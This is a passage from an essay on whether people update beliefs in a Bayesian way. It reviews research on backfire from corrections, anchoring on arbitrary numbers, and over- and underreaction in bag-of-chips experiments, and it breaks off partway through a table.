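But most corrections are not reports of that kind. In the 2022 experiments, each one repeated the claim, said it was false and gave a short explanation that cited a reputable source. How much a flat verdict should change someone's belief depends on how often they think the fact-checker would call the claim false if it were true, and how often if it were false. Suppose a partisan thinks that a hostile fact-checker rejects 90% of their party's true claims and 95% of its false ones. A verdict of "false" then lowers their belief in a claim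 from 50% to 49%. If they think the fact-checker rejects everything, their belief stays at 50%. For it to rise to 60%, they would have to think the fact-checker one and a half times as likely to reject a true claim as a false one, which even people who despise fact-checkers seldom have a reason to believe.

A Bayesian who expects a source to be slanted will therefore ignore its verdict, and will move away from its message only when the message could have been stronger. This fits the earlier experiment with sticks, in which weak evidence backfired only among judges who expected to see the strongest stick. Because most experiments on corrections give people fairly strong evidence, the biased-source model predicts their results, but so does a simple rule of always moving part of the way toward the message.

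The results count more heavily against models that treat backfire as a general law. In some models of opinion dynamics, people move further apart once their opinions differ by more than a certain amount. In the biased-source model, by contrast, backfire disappears when the message is far from what the person already believes. Backfire also isn't needed to explain why false beliefs last. Nyhan, in *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions*, notes that false beliefs typically survive for years after they are debunked, and blames politicians and media that keep repeating them and tie them to group identities. Corrections usually make people's beliefs somewhat more accurate, but a single correction competes with a steady supply of opposing messages.

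## Anchoring on arbitrary numbers

The messages discussed so far came from sources that might have known something about the question. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 experiment, people saw a number from a rigged wheel, which gave no information about the question. They first said whether a percentage was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The wheel led people to answer 25% when it stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

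The two numbers were 55 points apart and the answers were 20 points apart, or 36% of the gap. Researchers call this percentage the *anchoring index*. It corresponds to the fraction w in the linear rule, and it is almost the same as the 37% that people move towards an adviser whose quality they know nothing about. The procedures differ, because advice experiments ask for a first estimate before giving the advice, but it is still odd that people give a number from a wheel about as much weight as advice from a person.

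No prior can justify shifting an estimate toward an irrelevant number. The correct shift is zero even if the prior is skewed, heavy-tailed or two-peaked. Chambers and Healy's theorem shows that for any single change of opinion, some set of assumptions would fit it, but this doesn't justify the shift either. The theorem assumes that the signal is the truth plus noise, and someone who knows that the number is random doesn't believe that.

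One can defend the participants by arguing that they thought the number might be relevant, or that they stopped while still working towards the right answer.

### The number as a hint

In ordinary conversation, someone who asks "Is it more or less than 65?" usually has a reason for choosing 65. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, argue that it is reasonable to treat such a question as a clue. They think a weaker version of the argument might apply even to the wheel. An experimenter would be unlikely to ask whether the percentage is above or below a number if the answer were obvious, so the question suggests that the number is plausible.

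Someone who reasons like this will treat the number as a noisy report and combine it with their own estimate. Under the linear rule, the wheel results imply that people's own estimate was about 34% and that they moved 36% of the way to the number. They must then have thought the variance of the noise was 1.75 times that of their prior. The rule has two adjustable quantities and only two results to fit, so its perfect fit is no evidence for it.

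Turner and Schley (2016) developed this idea into the Anchor Integration Model, which describes an anchor's effect as a Bayesian combination of the anchor and what the person already knows. They offer it as a tool for measuring anchoring effects and fit it to two experiments. The model doesn't address whether people should combine the two, so a good fit doesn't show that anchoring is rational.

If people suspect that the number is a hint, the fraction of the way they should move toward it is the probability that it is informative multiplied by the weight an informative number deserves, as with the source that sometimes knows nothing. Suppose a genuine hint deserves a weight of one half, like the opinion of an equal. To move about 36% of the way, people must then be about 73% sure that the experimenter is hinting. That is a high probability, given that they have just watched a wheel produce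 the number.

### When people know the number means nothing

If people are anchored only because they suspect the number is a hint about value, anchoring should vanish once they are convinced the number is random. Some experiments on prices support this. Dan Ariely and colleagues asked people whether they would pay the last two digits of their social security number, in dollars, for goods such as wine and chocolate. People with high digits then bid 60% to 120% more than people with low ones. When Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson asked people whether such a number was informative, quite a few said yes, although it has no bearing on what wine is worth. Other economists later made the randomness plainer. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis used a spreadsheet's random-number button, and Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof used a die roll. Neither team reproduced the effect.

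*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept. It found a moderate correlation between the anchor and the price, weaker than the early studies had reported.

Numbers that merely appear near a question have little or no effect on people's answers. In 2008, Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich reported that these *incidental anchors*, such as the number on an athlete's shirt, do pull estimates toward them. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) disputes their finding and notes that David Shanks and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in a meta-analysis and new experiments. The weak or absent effect fits the hint account, because nobody has asked participants to compare anything with the shirt number.

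By contrast, anchoring with the usual comparison question is one of the most reliable effects in psychology. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis by Dan Schley and Evan Weingarten, covers 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. The average difference is 0.825 standard deviations, and it remains large after corrections for publication bias. If answers are normally distributed, a random person shown the high anchor will give a higher answer than a random person shown the low one about 72% of the time. But results vary greatly between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular experiment. The meta-analysis also finds reduced or null effects for incidental anchors.

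Most of these studies didn't convince people that the number was meaningless. Many recent ones present it as another participant's answer, which makes it ordinary advice. So a large average effect is compatible with the hint account.

An experiment by Timothy Wilson and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the idea that people treat anchors as hints. They asked people how many physicians the local phone book listed, after showing some of them an anchor. They were not offering the number as a hint, since they warned these people that it would contaminate their answers and asked them to correct for it. The answers were still higher than those of people who had seen no anchor.

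People who know more about a quantity are less easily anchored. In a 1995 study by Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman, the correlation between people's confidence about a question and its anchoring index was −0.68. The linear rule predicts this because w falls as the prior gets narrower, but the theory that people stop thinking too soon also predicts it.

### Stopping before the answer is reached

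Lieder and colleagues' main defence applies even when the number is uninformative. They assume that finding the centre of one's own beliefs takes time, and that people approach it in small steps from some starting value.

1. The person has a probability distribution for the unknown quantity, based on everything they know, but can only compare the plausibility of one value with that of another.
2. They take the anchor as their first estimate.
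3. They consider a random change to the estimate, which is equally likely to be upwards or downwards.
4. If the new value is more probable, they adopt it. If it is less probable, they adopt it with a probability equal to the new value's probability density divided by the old one's.
5. They repeat the last two steps a planned number of times and report the value they have reached.

Suppose a person's beliefs follow a standard normal distribution and the anchor is 3. A change to 2.5 makes the estimate about four times as probable, so they accept it. A change to 3.5 makes it only a fifth as probable, so they accept it one time in five. The estimate tends to move towards 0, with occasional steps away from it. Statisticians call this procedure the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm and use it to sample from distributions that are too complicated to sample directly. After enough steps, the starting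 value no longer matters, and the chance of ending at any value matches the person's beliefs.

Each step reduces an upper limit on the average error by a constant factor, r. If the error itself shrinks at this rate, then after t steps from an anchor a,

average estimate = m + rᵗ(a − m)

where m is the mean of the person's beliefs. With r = 0.9, an anchor 10 units away from m leaves a bias of 9 units after one step, 3.5 after ten and 1.2 after twenty. Every step takes the same time, but each removes less bias than the one before.

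Lieder and colleagues assume that people choose the number of steps that minimises the expected penalty for error plus the penalty for time. For a simple example that ignores the random scatter of the estimates, suppose a person loses 1 point for each unit of error and 0.1 points for each step. Each step removes a tenth of the remaining bias, so another step is worth taking only while the bias is above 1 unit. A person who starts 10 units away takes 22 steps and stops with 0.98 units of bias left. If they lose 0.4 points per step instead, they stop after 9 steps with 3.9 units left. In both cases they know that further thought would improve the estimate, but by too little to make up for the time penalty.

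The model predicts that people will be anchored more strongly when they lose more by taking time, and less strongly when they lose more by making errors. This should hold both for anchors an experimenter supplies and for those people think of themselves. For example, an American guessing the boiling point of water on Mount Everest may start from 212°F and adjust downwards. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (Epley and Gilovich, 2006) also finds that people adjust too little from such starting values. Epley and Gilovich's explanation is that people stop at the first value that seems plausible, which tends to lie on the anchor's side of the plausible range.

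### What the two accounts defend

According to the hint account, people use Bayes' rule correctly, and their only mistake is to think that an irrelevant number is informative. Whether that mistake is reasonable depends on what the experimenter told them.

Lieder and colleagues defend *resource-rationality*, the best use of limited time and mental effort. They give up exact Bayesian updating, since two people with identical knowledge will report different estimates if they start from different numbers. This way of thinking may be sensible even though the starting number is not evidence about the answer.

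Even if anchoring is a rational use of limited time, the model still needs a reason for people to start from the wheel's number. Someone who thinks the answer is about 34% would reach it sooner by starting there than from 65%. Lieder and colleagues suggest that using a number already in mind saves the effort of producing another, especially for people who know almost nothing about the subject. They regard it as an open question whether people choose their anchors rationally.

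Fumarola, Kusmierz and Dekker (2024), in *"Bayesian anchoring" and the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes*, object to the steps themselves, because a person can compare the probabilities of two values only after bringing together everything they know about the quantity, which is the part that takes time. In their alternative, a person in a hurry takes in one piece of knowledge at a time and updates by Bayes' rule. The prior gives some probability p₀ to the anchor being *exactly* right and spreads the rest around it in a normal distribution.

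This turns arbitrary-number anchoring into a form of sticking to the first opinion. If p₀ is one half and both scales are 1, evidence for a value 1 unit from the anchor moves the estimate 24% of the way there. Evidence for a value 4 units away moves it 49% of the way, because it makes the anchor less likely to be right. The updating is exact, but the prior is indefensible when the anchor comes from spinning a wheel, because nobody has grounds for thinking that a random number has an even chance of being exactly right.

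### How well the step-by-step model fits

Lieder and colleagues simulated a range of published experiments. They first asked separate groups of people what they believed about each quantity, which left the researchers less room to choose beliefs that suited the results. They then fitted the size of the steps and the penalty for time spent.

For Jacowitz and Kahneman's 15 questions, the model predicts an average anchoring index of 53%, close to the observed 48%. It also predicts moderately well which questions have the strongest anchoring, with a correlation of 0.62. When people start from a value they came up with themselves, they move about 81% of the way to the right answer in both the model and the data.

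Epley and Gilovich found that paying people for accuracy increased their adjustments from their own starting values but not from numbers the experimenters supplied. Many psychologists concluded that the two kinds of anchoring have different causes. Lieder and colleagues estimated that people took 5 steps from their own starting values without payment and 9 with it, and applied the same step counts to the supplied numbers. The model correctly predicted that payment would not increase adjustment there (44.5% of the distance without payment and 44.1% with it). People knew much less about the quantities in those questions, so they considered a wide range of values almost equally likely, and the extra steps led in the wrong direction almost as often as in the right one.

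Other results are less impressive. In a third set of experiments, the model predicts that payment would reduce anchoring by 42%, but the actual reduction was 8%. The fitted number of steps ranges from 5 to 1,000 across experiments, and the average step size from 0.01 to 488 units. Lieder and colleagues point out that a few large steps can have the same effect as many small ones, so these figures may exaggerate how much people's thinking varied. Still, a model with this much freedom can fit effects that aren't real. For example, it explains 93% of the variation between questions in how much a memory task reduced people's adjustments, but *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) reports that later attempts to replicate Epley and Gilovich's findings about such influences failed.

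### Charging people for time

A companion paper, *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018), tests the trade-off directly. People predicted when a passenger would board a bus, given the timetable, the passenger's arrival at the stop and ten earlier departure times. In some rounds they lost 30 points for every second they took, and in some they lost 10 points for every unit of error. In the first experiment, 24 people chose their own starting values. In the second, 43 people first said whether the passenger would leave before or after a given time. The table shows how far participants moved from the starting value toward the correct answer, as an estimated fraction of the full distance.

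| Charge for time | Penalty for error | From their own starting value | From a given number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| No | Yes | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Yes | No | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 42.5% | 32.0% |

In both experiments, people adjusted most when only errors were costly and least when only time was, as the model predicts.

However, these percentages don't measure anchoring alone. Lieder and colleagues calculated them by comparing people's predictions with the actual departure times, which were partly random. Even the best forecaster will guess too late for buses that happen to be early and too early for buses that happen to be late. If the available information accounted for half the variance in departure times, that forecaster would score 50% without any anchoring. The scores therefore show how well people used the information, and almost any theory in which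 people try harder when errors have worse consequences predicts the same pattern.

The given numbers had an effect of their own. People predicted an average delay of 12.1 minutes after the later time and 10.0 after the earlier one. But the same calculation gives estimated starting values of 12.7 and 9.7 minutes. In the paper's example timetable, the buses are 20 minutes apart, and the given times would be delays of 23 and 3 minutes. If people had started from those numbers, the estimated starting values should have been much closer to them.

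### Giving people less time

Röseler and colleagues ran four preregistered studies with 898 people to test whether anchoring gets stronger when people have less time to adjust. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing numbers that were half or twice the true length. High numbers raised the estimates by about 1,570 kilometres on average. A time limit cut the median task time from 266 to 124 seconds, but the effect of the numbers hardly changed (1,629 kilometres with the limit and 1,507 without). In the last study, 368 people answered standard anchoring questions in an average of 4.2 seconds under time pressure and 9.9 seconds without. Anchoring was strong in both conditions but not significantly stronger under pressure. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

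Röseler and colleagues designed these studies to test a simpler model in which people adjust in one direction only, and they suggest that people may instead move back and forth. Lieder and colleagues' model already allows movement in both directions, but it still predicts that less time means more anchoring. The results could still fit that model if people who are short of time think faster instead of stopping earlier, or if people know too little about a question for extra adjustment steps to help. The second explanation is weak for the river questions, because the researchers told people whether the true length was above or below the number.

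In the second study, people estimated the distances between cities by clicking on a line from 0 to 1,300 kilometres, and anchoring reversed. For cities 411 kilometres apart, they guessed about 440 kilometres after a high number and about 630 after a low one. Röseler and colleagues take this as evidence that anchoring depends on how people give their answers. But they had again told people whether the truth was above or below the number. Someone told that a distance is more than a low number should rule out everything below it, and someone told that it is less than a high number should rule out everything above it. On a line with fixed ends, the first person may well end up with the higher estimate, so a Bayesian given a true hint would show roughly the same reversal.

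Anchoring also disappeared in the third study, in which people chose between two answers, but that study had only 60 participants.

Neither account covers everything that affects anchoring. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) reports that people avoid adjustments that feel too large. They were less likely to adjust by at least 6 units when the maximum adjustment allowed was 6 than when it was 15. A Bayesian might take the maximum as a hint about the answer. Chapman and Johnson think that an anchor brings to mind the features it shares with the target. *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring* (Harris and Speekenbrink, 2016) shows that an anchor can work even when it is in different units from the answer. Starting values cannot explain this result, because nobody can adjust from a length to a weight. However, a question about whether an animal is longer than 30 metres could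 well suggest that it is heavy.

It is hard to choose between these explanations by studying which people are most easily anchored. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that the usual measures of susceptibility do not reliably distinguish one person from another.

### Absurd numbers

Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler asked some people whether Mahatma Gandhi died before or after the age of 9, and others whether he died before or after 140. When both groups then guessed his age at death, their average guesses were 50 and 67. The anchors were 131 years apart and the average guesses 17 years apart, which gives an anchoring index of 13%. This is far below the 48% in Jacowitz and Kahneman's study, where the anchors came from within the range of ordinary guesses.

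These studies asked different questions, but a 1994 experiment by Chapman and Johnson suggests the same thing. Raising an already unrealistic anchor increased the bias less than raising a realistic one by the same amount. This looks like a bounded shift, in which the change in opinion levels off as the anchor becomes more extreme.

Other studies found different curves. J. Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker asked business students whether Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe before or after a year equal to 400 plus the last three digits of the student's phone number. Their estimates of the date rose in a straight line as that year went from about 500 to 1300. The correct year is 451, but people without an anchor guess about 950 on average, so few of these numbers would have seemed absurd. But Rüdiger Pohl found no anchoring when people judged the number implausible, which looks like bounded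 confidence.

On the hint account, bounded confidence is the right response to an absurd number. Someone who asks whether Gandhi died before or after the age of 140 is obviously not offering a serious estimate, so people should give almost no probability to the number being a hint and return to their own opinion. They would make a bounded shift only if they treated the question as a sincere report with Laplace noise, as if the questioner had greatly overestimated Gandhi's age, and there seems to be no reason to assume that.

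The step-by-step model has the opposite problem. If people take the same number of steps whatever the anchor, the formula for the average estimate leaves a fixed fraction of the anchor's distance from the centre of their beliefs, so the pull grows linearly without limit. The problem is worse in the algorithm itself. Far from the centre, people accept almost every step inwards and reject almost every step outwards, so the estimate moves by the same amount each time. With standard normal beliefs and steps, that amount is about 0.4 units. Five steps would take an estimate from 10 to 8, or from 100 to 98, so a more absurd anchor would have a stronger pull even relative to its distance. In Lieder and colleagues' simulation of the Attila experiment, the prediction for the highest anchor was more extreme than people's average answer.

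The model would produce a bounded shift if people chose how long to think for each anchor separately. In the earlier example, where each step loses a person 0.1 points and removes a tenth of the remaining bias, someone who starts 100 units away should take 44 steps instead of 22, and would stop just under 1 unit short, like the person who started 10 units away. But Lieder and colleagues assume that people settle on one number of steps that works well on average across anchors. They also suggest that people sometimes discard an implausible number and start from a better one. This would explain Pohl's result, but if people had done the same with the Gandhi question, their answers would not have depended on whether it mentioned 9 or 140.

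## Experiments in which the correct update is known

In the 1960s psychologists began to use a task in which they tell people both the prior and the accuracy of the signal, so Bayes' rule gives a single correct answer. Overreaction means shifting one's belief more than that answer requires, and underreaction means shifting it less. Wrong answers in this task are harder to defend as rational than those in an anchoring experiment, where participants may have taken the number for a hint and the experimenter can rarely prove otherwise.

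### Two bags of chips

An experimenter has two bags of poker chips. One holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other holds the reverse. The experimenter tosses a fair coin to pick a bag, draws a chip, shows it and puts it back. How likely is it that the chip came from the mostly red bag?

If the chip is red, the calculation is the same as for the asset whose price rose, and the answer is 70%. With several chips, odds are easier to use. They start at 1, and each red chip multiplies them by 7/3 and each blue chip by 3/7. A blue chip cancels a red one, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Eight red chips and four blue ones give odds of (7/3)⁴, about 30 to 1, or a probability of 97%.

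Edwards used this example in 1968 and reported that most people say roughly 70% or 80%. An answer of 70% would be correct after seeing one chip, but these people had seen twelve.

People seem to look at the proportion of red chips in a sample instead of the difference between the counts of the two colors. Benjamin describes a study in which Kahneman and Tversky asked about two decks of cards. Two-thirds of the cards in one deck carried the letter *a* and the rest *b*, and the other deck had the reverse. If a sample contains four *a*s and two *b*s, the probability that it came from the first deck is 80%. It is 94% for eight *a*s and four *b*s, and 99.9999% for forty and twenty. The median answers were 68%, 70% and 70%.

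### Grether's two exponents

In 1980 the economist David Grether introduced a formula that separates mistakes about the signal from mistakes about the prior:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d

Under Bayes' rule, both exponents are 1. A person with c below 1 underweights the signal, and a person with d below 1 underweights the prior, which psychologists call *base-rate neglect*. In Edwards's example the prior odds are 1, so d has no effect. An answer of 70% corresponds to a c of 0.25, and an answer of 80% to a c of about 0.41.

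Benjamin pooled results from 16 papers on tasks of this kind. When the two bags were equally likely, the average c was 0.20 overall and 0.38 in the studies that paid people for accuracy. After a single chip, it was 0.70 overall and 0.86 in the paid studies. So people underreact slightly to one chip and severely to a large sample. They also neglect base rates, which is compatible with underreaction because a person can give too little weight to both the signal and the prior.

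Base-rate neglect can make someone overreact, or even update in the wrong direction. Suppose the experimenter says there is an 80% chance that the mostly red bag is in use, so the prior odds are 4. A person with c = 1 and d = 1/2 treats these odds as 2.

| Chip drawn | Correct probability of the mostly red bag | This person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, from bags split 80/20 | 50% | 33% |
| Red, from bags split 80/20 | 94% | 89% |
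| Red, from bags split 60/40 | 86% | 75% |

The person overreacts to the surprising blue chip and underreacts to the expected red one. In the last row, their belief falls from the stated 80% to 75% after evidence in favour, which is a backfire even though nobody has exaggerated or left anything out.

### Weak and strong signals

The general finding of underreaction is partly due to the bags that experimenters chose. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) point out that none of the more than 500 experimental conditions in Benjamin's data used a signal that was right less than 60% of the time. They therefore tested a much wider range of signal accuracy.

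A computer picked a green or a purple deck with equal probability and drew one card, a diamond or a spade. The share of diamonds in one deck equalled the share of spades in the other, so a single number, the accuracy, describes how informative the card was. The accuracy took 16 values between 50.5% and about 95%. The analysis covers 500 people recruited online, who gave about 4,000 answers to questions of this type. Five participants, picked at random, received a bonus of $10 or $100, and more accurate answers gave them a better chance of getting $100.

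People overreacted when the accuracy was below 60% and underreacted when it was above about 67%. The estimated crossing point is 64%, with a standard error of one percentage point. If the strength S of a signal is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, the fitted curve is

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

The table shows what this curve implies. The decks are equally likely, so the correct answer equals the accuracy. The weight is Grether's c.

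| Accuracy of the card | Answer on the fitted curve | Weight on the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 51.1% | 2.25 |
| 55% | 56.5% | 1.29 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 68.5% | 0.92 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.73 |
| 95% | 88% | 0.68 |

People thus treated the weakest cards as more than twice as informative as they were, though this moved their answers by less than one percentage point. In another part of the experiment, where they could buy cards before guessing, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern in sports betting and share options, but had to use the time left before the outcome as a stand-in for the strength of the news.

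Their explanation is that people have only an imprecise sense of how strong a signal is, so they combine it with an expectation that signals are of moderate strength. On a logarithmic scale this is the linear rule again, with the exponent 0.76 as the fraction w. The explanation is Bayesian in a sense, but it treats participants as uncertain about the meaning of numbers they could read on the screen. People who did worse on a short test of careful reasoning made larger errors in both directions, and practice reduced the errors. These findings fit difficulty with the numbers better than unusual beliefs about the decks.

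### More bags and surprising draws

Ba and colleagues changed the number of bags, which in their case are types of asset. A good asset has a 70% chance of rising in price and a bad one has a 30% chance, and the two are equally likely. After one price rise, the expected chance of another should go from 50% to 58%. If three intermediate types are added, with chances of 40%, 50% and 60%, and all five types are equally likely, it should go only to 54%. The extra types make the price rise less informative, so someone who focuses on the best type will raise their estimate too far.

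That is what happened in the experiments, which had more than 2,000 participants. People generally underreacted when there were two equally likely bags, but with three, most overreacted at every signal accuracy tested. The overreaction grew as the number of bags rose to 11, and it was larger for noisier signals.

People gave too much probability to the bag that best matched the draw, and a separate experiment found that their attention went there too. Because the errors followed this pattern, Ba and colleagues reject the simpler explanation that people give much the same answer whatever the task, such as 56%, which would be too low with two bags and too high with five. A model with only blurred perception explained all of the explainable variation with two bags but only 36% of it with three or more. A model that adds selective attention explained 92%.

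When the two bags were not equally likely, people underreacted to the draw they expected and overreacted to the surprising one. They updated in the wrong direction nearly three times as often after a confirming draw as after a disconfirming one. Grether's formula gives this pattern when d is below 1, as in the example with the 80% prior. The large rational update to surprising news described earlier depends on a heavy-tailed prior, which people can't have here because the experimenter has told them the probability of each bag.

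*Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) presents a newer model in which people who overlook several features of a problem at once can overreact to both weak and strong signals. This suggests that the crossing point is not a fixed feature of human judgement.

### Doubting the experimenter

Stating the odds does not oblige anyone to believe them. A participant may suspect a trick, or think that nobody mixed the chips properly, and then update correctly on what they do believe. The model that Noor and Yang use for partly trusted sources, such as the tipster, makes this reply precise. If τ is the person's trust in the stated process, they apply Bayes' rule to a mixture of that process and an alternative of their own:

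likelihood used = τ × stated likelihood + (1 − τ) × likelihood under the alternative

Suppose the stated accuracy is 70%, trust is 0.6, and under the alternative the chip is equally likely to be red or blue whichever bag is in use. The person then uses an accuracy of 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%, so after one red chip they answer 62% instead of 70%.

Doubt has a larger effect when it concerns the whole sample. If someone thinks there is a 46% chance that all twelve of Edwards's chips are uninformative in this way, their correct answer is 75%, the middle of the range most people give. An observer who calls this underreaction is assuming that the person trusts the sample more than they do.

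Noor and Yang prove that people respond less to every signal from a source if they think it may be uninformative. To an outsider, this can look like a preference for one's own opinion. Suppose a source is 80% accurate, but a person who is 90% sure of a claim thinks there is only a 50% chance that the source is better than a coin toss. Unfavourable reports then lower their belief too little, and most reports are favourable, so on average their belief rises from 90% to about 91.4%. They did not expect this rise because they expected fewer favourable reports.

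The model also predicts that a rare signal will strengthen a person's doubts even if the likelihood ratio stays the same, as with the tipster who recommended few assets. This prediction distinguishes the model from ordinary underreaction.

A 1968 experiment by Lee Roy Beach, which Benjamin describes, fits this prediction. People saw a card with one of the letters A to F and judged which of two decks it came from. For one group, F had a probability of 3% in one deck and 6% in the other. For another group, the probabilities were 16% and 32%. After seeing an F, both groups should have given a 67% probability to the deck where F was more likely, but people underreacted more when the letters were rarer. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that all six letters are equally likely in both decks should answer 62% for the rare F and 65% for the common one.

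Saeed (2026), in *Decomposing Belief Updating*, registered a newer test of how people handle likelihoods, with 800 planned participants. Participants see small samples from one of two bags. The four groups differ in whether they judge the probability of the sample, the probability of the bag or both, and in whether they see the correct likelihoods first. Noor and Yang report that Saeed found people changed their beliefs less on average when the signal was rarer in both states, with the prior and the likelihood ratio held fixed. Doubt could explain this, but so could difficulty, because Saeed's plan varies the number of draws, and any particular result of a long series of draws is both rarer and harder to assess. Beach avoided this problem by using single letters.

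Noor and Yang also cite an experiment by Hu (2026), who looked at beliefs after sequences of different lengths and found that 95% of people behaved as though they were not completely confident in the stated process. But Hu inferred this from the pattern of their beliefs, and a person who trusts the experimenter but handles probabilities clumsily may produce a similar pattern.

Other evidence suggests that doubt about the experimenter is unlikely to explain most of the underreaction. In many of the older experiments, people watched the experimenter draw the chips. Studies that paid for accuracy also found less underreaction, although they may have differed in other ways. Payment gives people a reason to think harder but no reason to trust the experimenter more.

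### What doubt leaves unexplained

A person with the 46% doubt that accounted for Edwards's example would answer 65%, 74% and 97% in Kahneman and Tversky's three problems. The first two answers are close to the medians, but the third median was 70%. A sample of forty and twenty is so unlikely to come from a fair coin that it should restore the person's trust. A more suspicious participant might think that the experimenter would show two-thirds *a*s whichever deck was in use, and would then stay near 70% however large the sample. But the median answers also followed the sample proportion when it changed, so the amount of suspicion would have to change with it.

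Overreaction is even harder to explain. Under this model, a person overreacts if they suspect that the signal is *more* informative than the experimenter said. If their trust is 0.74 and the alternative they suspect is 64% accurate, they overreact when the stated accuracy is below 64% and underreact when it is above, as in the card experiment. They answer 83% when the stated accuracy is 90%. For the weakest card, however, they should answer 54%, while the fitted curve gives 51%. The model can explain the experiments with more bags only if people have the odder suspicion that draws reveal more than the experimenter said when there are three bags but less when there are two. Noor and Yang prove more generally that no single alternative makes a person overreact to rare signals under every stated process, although an uninformative alternative makes them underreact under every one.

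Doubt about the stated *prior* would explain why people move too far after surprising draws and sometimes the wrong way after expected ones. Someone who hears "80%" but believes 67% will give exactly the answers in the table for d = 1/2. An experimenter can check for this doubt by asking people for their belief before the draw.

In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (Chan, Charness and colleagues, 2025), people saw a grid of 100 black and white squares, in which each white square stood for a successful project. The grid appeared for a quarter of a second or for up to 30 seconds. People then estimated the probability that a randomly picked project was a success, saw the result of a test that was 60% or 80% accurate, and estimated the probability again. A Bayesian who thinks the share of white squares is equally likely to be 60% or 80% should update exactly like one who is sure it is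 70%, because the probability of success depends only on the average share.

People gave less weight to the prior and more to the test when they had seen the grid only briefly. A vaguer prior does justify a larger shift when estimating an unknown quantity, and people may have applied that rule here, where it does not hold. A Bayesian could object that the payment scheme rewarded people for naming the most likely share, which may differ from the average. All participants also saw the briefly shown grids first, so practice may explain part of the difference.

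Varying the order of signals gives a cleaner test. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) showed people four signals one at a time, each with an accuracy of 60% or 80%, and asked for their belief after each. If three signals support one state and one supports the other, a Bayesian ends at the same belief wherever the conflicting signal falls (94% for the better-supported state when the accuracy is 80%). But the order affected the final beliefs of between a quarter and a third of the participants. Their belief in the better-supported state was 25 to 57 percentage points lower when the conflicting signal came last, mainly because they then thought the other state was more likely.

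Noor and Yang's kind of doubt cannot explain this, because order has no effect in their model. A participant who thinks that the state may change between signals has a reason to give the latest one more weight, as with the drifting truth in the Kalman filter. But if signals are 80% accurate, and three signals for the right state are followed by one for the wrong state, participants would favour the wrong state only if they thought there was at least a 31% chance that the experimenter picks the state afresh before each new signal. At 31%, they should also end up about 79% confident in the right state if the conflicting signal came third, and 89% if it came second. Sarnoff found practically no difference between those two cases.

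The other participants, who ignored order, broke a different rule, that a Bayesian's latest belief should contain everything relevant from the earlier signals. Sarnoff tested this by giving the same people one-off problems, in which the stated prior matched a belief they had reached during a sequence and the next signal was the same. Their beliefs after that signal were up to 15 points more extreme in the sequence than in the one-off problems. Because Grether's formula uses only the latest belief and the new signal, it fits poorly after the first signal.

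Doubt about a source can also break this rule, but in the wrong direction, because a belief about the state does not record how much the person has come to trust the source. Suppose someone thinks a source is equally likely to be 80% accurate or no better than a coin toss. Starting from 50%, their belief rises to 65% after one favourable signal and 75% after two. In a fresh problem that starts at 65%, with their original doubts, one favourable signal raises it to 78%. Their beliefs should therefore be *less* extreme in the sequence than in the fresh problem.

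Many people seem to know that their latest belief is a poor summary of the evidence they have seen. In Kang, Agranov and colleagues (2026), *Do Individuals Treat Their Posterior Beliefs as Sufficient Statistics?*, 68% of participants preferred to look at the old signals again when new information was coming. The preference was stronger among people who were less confident in their own answer, which suggests that they doubted their own reasoning, although looking again is also sensible for a Bayesian who doubts the source.

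Answers also depend on how the experimenter asks the question. In *The inference-forecast gap in belief updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2026) found that people underreact when they infer the state behind a signal but overreact to the same signal when they forecast a future outcome. With the two bags of chips, the probability that the next chip is red is 30% plus 0.4 times the probability of the mostly red bag. A doubter who accepts this relation and raises the probability of the mostly red bag too little must also raise the probability of a red chip too little. Fan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to people using different shortcuts in the two tasks. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant story details shifted people's beliefs. A defender can say that participants took the details for hints, as with anchors, but this would not explain the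 gap between inferring and forecasting.

The mixture model also assumes that people who are unsure which of two accounts of a source is right will average over them. Aina and Schneider (2026), in *Weighting Competing Models*, tested this by giving people competing accounts of how the data arose. The most common response was to put full weight on the account that fitted the data best. Some people gave weight to several accounts, as a Bayesian would, but often with a systematic bias. Errors in weighting frequently made people more confident in the same state whatever data they saw, which Bayesian updating rules out.

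## What would show that an update is not Bayesian

If we may choose a person's assumptions after seeing how they responded to the data, we can describe them as a Bayesian even when they seem to have clearly broken Bayes' rule by growing more confident whatever the data show. Chambers and Healy's theorem already allows this for any single change of opinion, and more general theorems show that Bayes' rule then forbids very little.

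### What the theorems leave testable

Suppose a person thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true and then sees a red or a blue chip. The two colours turn up equally often, and we know how likely the person thinks the claim is after seeing each colour. Whether these beliefs fit Bayes' rule depends on how wrong we allow the person to be about the chips.

| What the person may be wrong about | What Bayes' rule still requires | 70% after red, 30% after blue | 90% after red, 45% after blue | 60% after red, 55% after blue |
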